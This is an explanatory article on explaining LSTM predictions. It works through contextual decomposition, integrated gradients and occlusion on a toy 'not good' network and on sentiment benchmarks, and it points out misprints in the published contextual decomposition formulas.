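# Contextual decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining LSTM predictions

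## What is an LSTM, and what does it mean to explain its prediction?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for ordered data, such as the words of a sentence. It takes in one element at a time, keeps a running memory, and multiplies whatever enters or leaves that memory by numbers between 0 and 1, called gates. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the design in 1997. By the mid-2010s LSTMs were standard in machine translation, image captioning and text classification. Transformers, a different architecture, later replaced them in most language work.

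When an LSTM labels a film review "negative", its output doesn't include a reason. Contextual decomposition (CD) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for finding the reason in a trained network. CD runs forward through the network and scores a chosen phrase, while LRP runs backward from the output and scores single words. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced CD. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) adapted LRP, which came from work on images, to LSTMs. In both methods, the LSTM's gates make it hard to assign these scores.

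### The six equations

Before an LSTM can process a word, the word has to become an embedding, a vector of numbers (300 of them in the networks of Murdoch and colleagues). Write $x_t$ for the embedding of the word at position $t$. The network combines it with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which the previous word left behind, and computes:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
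$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Training sets the values of the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias vectors $b$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Both running states, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$, start at zero.

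The first three lines define the gates. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new material enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ determines whether the old memory is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ determines whether the memory influences the output at the current step. Each gate multiplies another quantity, called its signal. The input gate's signal is $g_t$, the candidate content from the current word. The forget gate's signal is the old cell state, and the output gate's signal is the squashed new cell state.

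After the last word, at position $T$, a final linear layer turns $h_T$ into one score per class, $S_k = w_k^\top h_T$ (some networks add a bias). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $P_k = e^{S_k} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$. Explanations usually start from the score of a class, because its probability also depends on the other classes' scores.

Some LSTMs differ from this design. The original version lacked a forget gate, and some variants add "peephole" connections that feed the cell state to the gates. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava et al., 2015) compared the common design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate and the output tanh were the most important components. An explanation method that required removing the awkward multiplications would therefore be explaining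 a different and often weaker network.

### Why one word's effect depends on another

In a linear model of sentiment, each word has a fixed weight, so "good" adds the same amount to the score of every sentence that contains it. The list of weights is enough to explain a prediction.

In an LSTM, the product $i_t \odot g_t$ mixes the contributions of different words. Both the gate $i_t$ and the signal $g_t$ depend on the current word and, through $h_{t-1}$, on every earlier word. Changing an earlier word can therefore change how strongly a word such as "good" enters the memory. A later word can also use the forget gate to shrink what earlier words stored. Murdoch and colleagues treat these gate products as the way an LSTM models interactions between words, and they built contextual decomposition (CD) around them.

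The chapter *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) breaks the forward pass into linear mappings, gated products and accumulation (addition in the cell state). Sums are easy to divide among their inputs. If 3 and 5 make 8, their shares are 3 and 5. A product such as 0.19 × 0.96 can't be divided this way, because it becomes zero if either factor is zero. One could credit either factor with the whole product, split it in half, or split it in proportion to the factors' sizes. Much of the disagreement among explanation methods for LSTMs comes from how they divide products.

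### A two-word network

A network with a single unit is enough to show the problem. Let it process the two words "not" and "good", and let each embedding be one number: −1 for "not" and 2 for "good". The weight from word to signal, $W_g$, is 1. The weight from hidden state to input gate, $V_i$, is 4. All other weights and biases are 0, and the forget and output gates stay fixed at 1 (a real sigmoid only approaches 1). The score is the last hidden state, with positive values counting as positive sentiment. The equations shrink to

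$$i_t = \sigma(4h_{t-1}), \quad g_t = \tanh(x_t), \quad c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \quad h_t = \tanh(c_t).$$

| Word | Embedding | Input gate | Signal | Added to memory | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | 0.50 | −0.76 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.19 | 0.96 | +0.18 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At the first step the hidden state is zero, so the input gate is half open, at 0.50. "Not" adds −0.38 to the memory, which makes the hidden state −0.36. At the next word, this value is multiplied by 4, which nearly closes the gate, lowering it to σ(−1.45) = 0.19. "Good" has a strong signal of 0.96, but only 0.18 enters the memory. The final score is −0.20, mildly negative. If the gate had stayed at 0.50 for "good", the score would have been +0.10.

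The network is small enough to run on each word alone, with the other embedding set to zero. "Not" alone gives −0.36, "good" alone gives +0.45, and two zeros give 0. If the words acted independently, the pair would score about +0.08, but it scores −0.20. The gap of −0.28 is an interaction, the part of a phrase's effect that its words do not have separately. Almost all of it comes from the gate, and a little comes from the final tanh, which would make the output nonlinear even if the gate were fixed.

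### Attribution and faithfulness

An attribution gives each input a number that says how much it contributed for or against one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define this precisely in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a network function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. They use the baseline to represent absence because, they argue, people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For images, the baseline can be a black picture. Text has no obvious equivalent, and the usual choice is an embedding of zeros, which corresponds to no word.

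So the numbers depend on choices that the data do not settle. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should report them along with its heatmap (the input coloured by attribution). They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. On this view, deciding which of two conflicting explanations is correct often means deciding which requirements to keep.

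That is a fair warning, but it does not make all attributions equally good. An attribution should still be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A heatmap that highlights "terrible" in a negative review is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network used that word, which a reader cannot judge by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human-made labels. They also propose grading faithfulness by degree rather than requiring it in full, since any explanation simpler than the network will be wrong somewhere.

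They also identify an assumption behind every word-by-word heatmap, that parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The two-word network violates this assumption. Any method that assigns exactly one number to "not" and one to "good" has to include the −0.28 in one or both of them, and the two numbers will not show how it was allocated.

Researchers don't agree on whether an explanation should depend only on a network's inputs and outputs or also on its internal computation. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks which give the same output for every input also receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently, and they criticize LRP for not meeting this requirement. The requirement suits someone who wants to understand the network as a function, but someone who wants to know how it computed its answer may object that two networks can reach the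 same answer in different ways, so faithful explanations of them should differ. LRP and CD both work through the internal states, so how serious this criticism is for them depends on which kind of explanation is wanted. Neither kind can be checked directly for faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model, and calls this an open validation problem.

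### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Most attribution experiments on LSTMs use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher and colleagues published in 2013. It contains sentences from film reviews, each 2 to 52 words long, with 8,544 for training, 1,101 for validation and 2,210 for testing. The labels have five levels, from very negative to very positive, which many studies reduce to two. Unusually, SST labels the sentiment of every phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree as well as the whole sentence. Researchers can therefore compare how people judged "good" and "not good" with the scores a method gives each phrase.

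The phrase labels are convenient, but they come from people who judged each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object to using them to evaluate explanations of an LSTM, because an LSTM does take that context into account. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, agreement with the labels is primarily evidence that an explanation is plausible.

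The networks also make many mistakes on this data, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may look very odd. The LSTM of Murdoch and colleagues reached 87.2% accuracy on the two-class version, against 83.2% for a logistic regression that ignores word order. The two-directional LSTM that Arras and colleagues explained reached 82.9% with two classes and 46.3% with five.

### Gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to an input is the slope of the output there: how fast the score would change if the input moved a little. One early attribution method simply takes its size. For a word with embedding $x_t$, Arras and colleagues use the squared gradient summed over the embedding's dimensions,

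$$R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} S(x) \rVert^2.$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) used a related version, which takes the absolute slope of the training loss. Applied to a bidirectional LSTM reading "I hate the movie", it put nearly all the weight on "hate". Neither version's scores have a sign, so a word that counts against the predicted class looks the same as one that counts for it. Both measure sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution.

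Gradient × input restores the sign by multiplying the slope by the input itself:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} S(x)^\top x_t.$$

In a linear model this gives exactly weight times value, so it seems a natural choice. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass, regardless of sentence length.

In the two-word network, the slope for "good" is the product of three factors. The signal's tanh has a slope of 0.07 at 2, where the curve is saturated (almost flat). The input gate contributes 0.19 and the final tanh 0.96. The product of all three is 0.013, and multiplying by the embedding of "good", 2, gives +0.03. "Not" affects the score by two routes. The slope is 0.21 through its own entry in the memory and 0.11 through the gate on "good". The sum of the two slopes times 0.96 is 0.31, and multiplying by the embedding of "not", −1, gives −0.31. The squared gradients are 0.09 for "not" and 0.0002 for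 "good".

Gradient × input therefore gives "good" almost no relevance, although the word alone raises the score from 0 to +0.45. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to "good", which is close to zero because the signal is already near its maximum. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, on the flat part, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, even though the input caused the entire rise.

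Integrated gradients is their remedy. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the slopes met on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions then always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions in the two-word network are −0.55 for "not" and +0.35 for "good", which sum to −0.20, the difference between the two scores.

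The method takes extra computing time and can be hard to get working. A computer approximates the integral, usually in 20 to 300 steps, each with its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system built from LSTMs, because it was so strongly nonlinear. Murdoch and colleagues had trouble getting sensible values. After corresponding with the method's creators, they used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores of each review. On Yelp reviews, numerical problems still made the output unusable for about 6% of the samples.

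### Occlusion

A more direct approach is to take a word away and see what happens. Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, sets one embedding to zero and records the change in the output. Arras and colleagues distinguish a version measured on scores from one measured on probabilities:

$$R_t = S_k(x) - S_k(x_{|x_t=0}), \qquad R_t = P_k(x) - P_k(x_{|x_t=0}).$$

The probability version also depends on the other classes' scores. If removing a word raises every score by the same amount, the score version shows a change but the probability version shows none.

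Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a similar method to LSTMs trained on SST, measuring the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label when each word was erased. Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a sentence with a very positive label. A squared gradient is never negative, so it could not have singled out the word in this way.

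Occlusion needs a separate forward pass for each word, so the computation grows with the square of the sentence length. A 20-word sentence takes about 400 LSTM steps, compared with 40 for one forward and one backward pass. Occlusion also gives the network inputs unlike its training data, so a drop in the score may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the importance of the missing word.

Removing "not" changes the two-word network's score from −0.20 to +0.45, so "not" receives −0.64. Removing "good" changes the score to −0.36, so "good" receives +0.17. Using the change in probability instead requires a second class. With that class's score fixed at 0, "not" receives −0.16 and "good" receives +0.04.

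| Method | "not" | "good" | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0.09 | 0.0002 | one forward, one backward |
| Gradient × input | −0.31 | +0.03 | one forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients | −0.55 | +0.35 | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Occlusion, on the score | −0.64 | +0.17 | one forward per word, plus the original |
| Occlusion, on the probability | −0.16 | +0.04 | one forward per word, plus the original |

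The three signed methods that work on the score all give "not" a negative score and "good" a positive one, but their scores for "good" differ more than tenfold. Each occlusion score is exactly the sum of the word's separate effect and the interaction between the two words. The −0.64 for "not" is its separate effect of −0.36 plus the interaction of −0.28, and the +0.17 for "good" is +0.45 plus the same −0.28. Occlusion therefore counts the interaction twice, and its scores add up to about −0.48 for a prediction of −0.20. Integrated gradients counts it once, assigning roughly two thirds to "not" and one third to "good". But someone who saw only the resulting scores, −0.55 and +0.35, could not tell from them that the words had interacted. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method ranks the inputs but does not address the interactions between them.

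## How does contextual decomposition separate a phrase from its context?

Occlusion and integrated gradients vary an LSTM's input and record how the score changes. Contextual decomposition starts from the LSTM's equations instead. The cell state is a running sum, which divides exactly into its terms, so it should be possible to attribute each part of it to the words that added it. The method does this for a chosen phrase, and was developed from a simpler method that scored single words.

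### Cell decomposition

The year before CD, Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, credited each word with the change it makes to the cell state as the network reads it. The final hidden state is $o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$. Because the cell state starts at zero, $\tanh(c_T)$ is the sum of the steps $\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})$ over all the words. The score of class $k$ therefore splits into one term per word:

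$$S_k = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_k^\top \big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\big).$$

Murdoch and Szlam take the exponential of each term, which turns the sum into a product of factors. A factor of 1 means the word made no difference. In the two-word "not good" network, the terms are −0.36 for "not" and +0.17 for "good", so the factors are 0.70 and 1.18.

This version measures the change each word made when it was read and ignores how later forget gates reduced that change. Suppose a third word, with an embedding of zero, followed "not good" and set the forget gate to 0.1. Only a tenth of the memory would remain, and the score would shrink from −0.20 to −0.02. "Not" would still receive −0.36 and "good" +0.17, and the third word would receive +0.18 for erasing most of the memory.

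Murdoch and Szlam's second version corrects this. Unrolling the update of the cell state gives

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot g_j,$$

where $e_j$ is what remains at the end of the content that entered with word $j$. They then replace $c_j$ in the first formula with the running total $e_1 + \ldots + e_j$. In the three-word example the terms become −0.04, +0.02 and 0. They call this the additive cell decomposition, and they found it much less noisy. For a question about the cast of the film *West Is West*, it gave most words of the article a factor of 1 and picked out "it stars" and the actor's name, while the scores of the first version swung widely from word to word.

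To test the scores, they built a crude imitation of the LSTM from them. They collected runs of consecutive words that each had a factor above 1.1 for some class, and ranked these phrases by how much more they contributed on average to one class than to the other. The imitation returns the class of the highest-ranked phrase that occurs in a document. They did this for Yelp reviews, SST and, with some changes, WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films.

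| Accuracy (%) | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from the additive cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from the first version | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Both versions beat gradients by a wide margin. The additive version does best on Yelp and WikiMovies but not on SST, although Murdoch and Szlam write that it equals or outperforms the first version. They attribute the larger gap on Yelp to its long reviews, which average about 160 words, because noisy scores are more likely to lead to a wrong phrase in a longer text.

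The imitation misclassified one SST sentence as positive because it contained "witty dialogue", even though that dialogue "is treated with a baffling casual approach". The LSTM classified the sentence correctly. Murdoch and Szlam describe their method as a first-order approximation that misses some of the relationships the LSTM has learned.

Part of the problem is that $e_j$ contains the gate $i_j$ and the signal $g_j$ as the network computed them, and both depend on every earlier word through the hidden state. In the two-word network, the +0.17 for "good" includes the effect of "not" closing the gate. This score equals the occlusion score of "good", since removing the last word leaves the memory as it was after the first. Cell decomposition sorts the memory by when its content arrived, but separating a phrase from its context requires sorting it by which words the content depends on.

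### Two parts for every state

CD begins with a choice of phrase, the words from position $q$ to position $r$. A single word or a whole sentence also counts as a phrase. At every step, CD then writes both states of the LSTM as sums of two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t.$$

Murdoch and colleagues define the beta part as the contribution made solely by the phrase, and the gamma part as every contribution that at least partly involves something outside it. An effect that depends on both the phrase and its context therefore belongs to gamma. All four parts start at zero.

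The network itself does not change. CD runs the trained LSTM as usual, with the same gates and the same output, and keeps account of the two parts alongside. At the last step the score of class $k$ is

$$S_k = w_k^\top \beta_T + w_k^\top \gamma_T,$$

and the first term is the phrase's score. Because it feeds into a softmax, Murdoch and colleagues interpret it like a coefficient in logistic regression, as an amount added to or taken from the evidence for a class. A bias in the final layer, if there is one, belongs to neither part.

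The difficulty is carrying the split from one step to the next. The matrices $W$ and $V$ preserve it, since $V h_{t-1} = V\beta_{t-1} + V\gamma_{t-1}$. The sigmoid and tanh are harder to split because they are nonlinear, and the gates are harder because they multiply quantities that each have two parts.

### Linearising a gate

The inside of the input gate is a sum of four terms: the current word $W_i x_t$, the phrase so far $V_i \beta_{t-1}$, the context so far $V_i \gamma_{t-1}$, and the bias $b_i$. Linearisation rewrites the sigmoid of this sum as a sum of four shares, one for each term:

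$$i_t = i^x_t + i^\beta_t + i^\gamma_t + i^b_t.$$

Murdoch and colleagues write the current word's share, $i^x_t$, as $L_\sigma(W_i x_t)$, and the other three in the same way.

CD finds the shares by adding the terms one at a time and noting how far the function moves at each addition. This is what cell decomposition did with the words of a sentence, but there the words came in a fixed order. The four terms inside a gate have no natural order, and the order matters. Take $\tanh(1 + 1) = 0.96$. The term that goes first moves the function from 0 to 0.76, and the term that goes second moves it only from 0.76 to 0.96, because the curve is flattening. So Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders, which here gives each term 0.48. For two terms the rule is

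$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(y_1) + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\big),$$

and for $N$ terms it is the same average over all $N!$ orders. $N$ is never more than 4.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings in game theory. The players join one by one, each is credited with the change in the total when they join, and each player's credits are averaged over every order of joining. If the players are the terms and the winnings are the tanh of the sum of the terms that have joined, the average over all orders is each term's Shapley value.

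For the method as a whole, Murdoch and colleagues claim only that the linearisation can be viewed as an approximation to Shapley values. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) presents CD as a way to approximate them with little computation. Computing exact Shapley values for the words of a sentence would require the network's output for every subset of the words, about a million subsets for a 20-word sentence. CD averages separately inside each activation function, whose input is a sum of at most four terms.

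The word "linearise" can mislead because the functions $L$ are still nonlinear, so Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, speak of factorising instead. In the formula, the share of $y_1$ depends on $y_2$. An appendix to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) calls the decomposition "necessarily approximate". The split is approximate in that another rule for dividing the tanh would give different shares, but the shares always add up to exactly the value that the network computed.

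### The bias goes first

Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they averaged only over the orders in which the bias, one of the four terms, comes first. This leaves 6 of the 24 possible orders.

The paper does not explain why it singles out the bias in a sigmoid, but there is a reason to do so. The tanh of zero is zero, but the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so a gate is half open even when its input is zero. For the shares to add up to the gate's value, this 0.5 must be assigned to some term. If the shares are averaged over all orders, the 0.5 goes to whichever term comes first in each order, so even a term equal to zero receives part of it. If the bias always comes first, its share is all of $\sigma(b_i)$, which is how far the gate is open before any word has an effect. The other terms then share the change from that value, so their shares can be negative although the gate's value never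 is.

Jumelet and colleagues object that fixing the bias's place in the order makes its share too large, since that share no longer depends on the size of the other terms. In $\tanh(1+1)$, if one term is a bias, it gets 0.76 and the other gets 0.20, whereas averaging over both orders gives each 0.48. They argue for using all the orders, and switching to this changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

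### Which products count as the phrase's own

Once each gate is a sum, the products in the update of the cell state expand like brackets in school algebra. With the forget gate's shares labelled like those of the input gate, the old memory contributes

$$f_t \odot c_{t-1} = \big(f^x_t + f^\beta_t + f^\gamma_t + f^b_t\big) \odot (\beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1}),$$

which makes 8 cross-terms. The new content $i_t \odot g_t$ has four shares on each side and makes 16 more. Every cross-term has a definite origin on both sides, and that origin decides where it goes.

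The table below shows how contextual decomposition assigns the new content at a step inside the phrase. Its rows are the shares of the input gate, and its columns are the shares of the signal.

| Gate share ↓ / signal share → | Current word | Phrase so far | Context so far | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | beta | beta | gamma | beta |
| Phrase so far | beta | beta | gamma | beta |
| Context so far | gamma | gamma | gamma | gamma |
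| Bias | beta | beta | gamma | gamma |

A product goes to beta if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Any product with a factor from the context goes to gamma, and so does the product of the two biases, because it doesn't depend on any word. As a result, gamma is not zero in a network with biases even when the phrase is the whole sentence. Jumelet and colleagues, following later work by Singh and others, assign the bias-by-bias product to beta whenever the current word is part of the phrase.

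The old memory is split in the same way. The phrase's part of it, $\beta^c_{t-1}$, is multiplied by each share of the forget gate. The products with the phrase's own shares and the bias's share stay in beta, and the product with the context's share goes to gamma. The context's part of the old memory goes entirely to gamma.

Suppose the phrase has stored 0.5, and a later word outside the phrase lowers the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.1, so the network retains only 0.05. CD splits the gate into 0.9 from the bias and −0.8 from the later word. Beta, the phrase's part, therefore keeps 0.45, and gamma, the remainder, receives −0.40. CD thus keeps most of the phrase's contribution and counts the later word's effect as an opposing contribution from the context. This is why CD can score "favorite" as positive inside a phrase such as "used to be my favorite". Splitting the gate this way is a convention,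 since one could equally say that the network has forgotten the word. Jumelet and colleagues later generalised the method so that other sets of cross-terms can be assigned to the phrase.

They also differ from the original in adding the current word to the phrase's part or the context's part before linearising. This leaves three shares per gate and 15 cross-terms in all, 5 of them in beta. The original has 24 cross-terms, with 11 in beta for a step inside the phrase. The principle is the same, but the numbers can differ slightly because the share of a combined term is not always the sum of the separate shares.

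### The output gate stays whole

After the cell state comes the hidden state, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. CD splits the tanh between $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ using the two-term rule, and multiplies both shares by the complete output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t).$$

Murdoch and colleagues say they left the output gate whole because decomposing it in the same way as the forget gate did not improve their results. They give no figures for the comparison.

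Multiplying the phrase's part by the full value of the output gate departs from the definition of beta, because the output gate depends on the context just as the other gates do. If a word outside the phrase lowers a unit's last output gate from 0.9 to 0.3, the phrase's contribution through that unit falls to a third of its previous value, whereas the same word's effect through the forget gate would be counted in gamma. Jumelet and colleagues split the output gate in their version and assign only the shares of the phrase and the bias to beta.

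Context can also enter beta through the tanh, since the share assigned to $\beta^c_t$ depends on $\gamma^c_t$. Kersten and colleagues used a stricter rule when they extended CD to a network that combines LSTMs with attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers. They applied the attention layer's softmax to the phrase's part alone, called the result beta, and assigned the rest of the full output to gamma. They treated layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, in much the same way. The phrase always comes first in the ordering, so no information from gamma can enter beta at that point. They kept the Shapley-style average for the LSTM's gates.

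### Before, during and after the phrase

The same recursion runs over the whole sentence, but the current word belongs to the phrase only while $q \le t \le r$. It is convenient to collect the part of each gate, and of the signal, that comes from the phrase. Write

$$\tilde f_t = L_\sigma(V_f \beta_{t-1}) + \mathbb{1}_{q \le t \le r}\, L_\sigma(W_f x_t),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and define $\tilde i_t$ and $\tilde g_t$ in the same way (with $L_{\tanh}$ for $\tilde g_t$). All the rules for the cell state then fit into two lines:

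$$\beta^c_t = \big(\tilde f_t + L_\sigma(b_f)\big) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + \tilde i_t \odot \big(\tilde g_t + L_{\tanh}(b_g)\big) + L_\sigma(b_i) \odot \tilde g_t,$$
$$\gamma^c_t = c_t - \beta^c_t.$$

Before the phrase begins, beta is zero. These lines keep it at zero because nothing from the phrase has been stored yet, and $\tilde i_t$ and $\tilde g_t$ are zero without input from the phrase. Gamma holds everything the network has read so far. Jumelet and colleagues also put the LSTM's initial states in gamma. They start their network from the state it reaches after reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which gave better results than starting at zero.

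The indicators switch on at the first word of the phrase, and beta receives the current word's products with itself and with the biases. At the second word, beta also receives products between the two words. For example, the first word can shift the input gate through $V_i\beta_{t-1}$, while the second supplies the signal that the gate scales.

After the phrase ends, the indicators become zero, but beta keeps changing. The biases and the phrase's own shares of the forget gate still determine how much of the stored content beta keeps. The phrase's hidden state also still contributes $V_g \beta_{t-1}$ to the signal, so the phrase can add new content to the memory while the network reads other words. Products that involve those words go to gamma. In an LSTM with several layers, beta and gamma each also feed into the corresponding part of the layer above.

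### "Not good", run three times

All the biases in the two-word network are zero, so the bias's share of the input gate is 0.50, the gate's starting value. The forget and output gates are fixed at 1, so they pass both parts on unchanged.

"Not" puts −0.38 into the memory and lowers the gate to 0.19 for "good". Linearisation splits the 0.19 into 0.50 for the bias and −0.31 for "not". Multiplying both shares by the signal of "good", 0.96, gives

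$$0.50 \times 0.96 = +0.48, \qquad -0.31 \times 0.96 = -0.30.$$

The +0.48 is the contribution of "good" when no word affects the gate. The −0.30 is the cross-term between the words, the product of the contribution of "not" to the gate and the contribution of "good" to the signal. The network adds their sum, 0.18, to its memory.

When the phrase is "good", the −0.38 from the first step belongs to gamma, the part of the cell state not credited to the phrase. The +0.48 comes from the phrase and a bias, so it goes to beta, the phrase's part. The −0.30 involves a gate share from the context, so it goes to gamma. The cell state of −0.20 is now split into +0.48 for the phrase and −0.68 for the rest. The last step is to divide the tanh of the cell state between these two parts. Adding +0.48 first raises the tanh from 0 to 0.45, and adding it second raises the tanh from −0.59 to −0.20. The CD score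 of "good" is the average of these two increases, +0.42.

When the phrase is "not", the −0.38 goes into beta at the first step. At the second step the current word is outside the phrase, so both products that contain that word's signal go to gamma, including the −0.30. The cell state is then −0.38 for the phrase and +0.18 for the rest, and after the tanh "not" has a score of −0.37.

"Not good" is the only phrase that contains both factors of the cross-term, so the −0.30 goes to beta. Gamma is then zero, and the phrase receives the network's entire score, −0.20.

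| Phrase | Cross-term of −0.30 | $\beta^c$ at the end | $\gamma^c$ at the end | CD score ($\beta$) | Rest ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | gamma | +0.48 | −0.68 | +0.42 | −0.62 |
| "not" | gamma | −0.38 | +0.18 | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| "not good" | beta | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

The two words' scores add up to +0.05, but the phrase scores −0.20. Unlike integrated gradients, CD does not make the words' scores sum to the output. It leaves the interaction between the words out of their individual scores and includes it in the phrase's score. Each word's score is close to the network's output for that word alone, which is +0.45 for "good" and −0.36 for "not". The small differences come from the averaging in the final tanh, where gamma influences beta's share. Applying Kersten and colleagues' phrase-first rule to that tanh would make both scores match those outputs exactly.

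The example also shows that CD's word scores can be far from the words' Shapley values. With two words, a word's Shapley value is the average of its effect alone and its effect when added to the other word, which gives +0.31 for "good" and −0.50 for "not". Shapley values divide the interaction equally between the two words. CD uses the Shapley rule inside each activation function, but then assigns every mixed product to gamma, so its word scores leave those products out.

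### Misprints in the general formula

The main text of *Beyond Word Importance* derives only the steps inside the phrase. An appendix gives the general recursion, but one of its conditions is wrong. In the line for the gamma part of the old memory, the product of the current word's forget-gate share and $\beta^c_{t-1}$ should count only at steps outside the phrase, which the appendix describes in words as $t < q$ or $t > r$. The printed indicator, $\mathbb{1}_{t>q,\,t<r}$, instead selects steps strictly inside the phrase.

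Code that follows the line as printed would count this product twice at the inner words of a phrase, once in beta and once in gamma, and omit it at every word after the phrase, so the two parts would no longer add up to the cell state. The corresponding line for the new content has $\mathbb{1}_{t<q,\,t>r}$, which agrees with the text if the comma means "or", so the signs in the faulty indicator were almost certainly reversed by mistake.

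The error remains in Murdoch (2019), *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the method and introduces other errors. Its general recursion omits the product of the phrase's share of the input gate and the current word's signal from both beta and gamma. In the two-word network this product is −0.30, and without it "not good" would score +0.10, mildly positive. The thesis also misprints the two-term rule for the tanh, with $\tanh(y_1)$ in place of $\tanh(y_2)$ at the end. The printed formula reduces to half of $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$, so both terms would always get the same share.

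Checking at each step that $\beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$ equals the network's $c_t$ reveals the faulty indicator and the missing product, but not the misprinted tanh rule, which splits the total into two equal halves that still add up to it.

### What it costs

CD needs one decomposed forward pass for each phrase, with no further training and no backward pass. This pass takes more computation than an ordinary one because it carries two parts of every state and evaluates each activation function at several partial sums (up to eight per gate, if three terms follow the bias). One pass gives the phrase's score for every class, since the final layer multiplies the same $\beta_T$ by each class's weights. This is useful in language models, where each word in the vocabulary is a class. Kersten and colleagues used models with vocabularies of 50,000 words.

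Scoring every word of a 20-word sentence takes 20 passes, the same number as occlusion, and scoring every run of consecutive words takes 210. The number of phrases grows with the square of the sentence's length, and the computation in each pass grows in proportion to the length, so scoring every phrase in a sentence twice as long takes roughly eight times the computation. The scores for long inputs are also hard to review, and Murdoch's thesis notes that the possible interactions soon become too numerous to inspect by hand.

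## How does relevance propagation pass through the gates of an LSTM?

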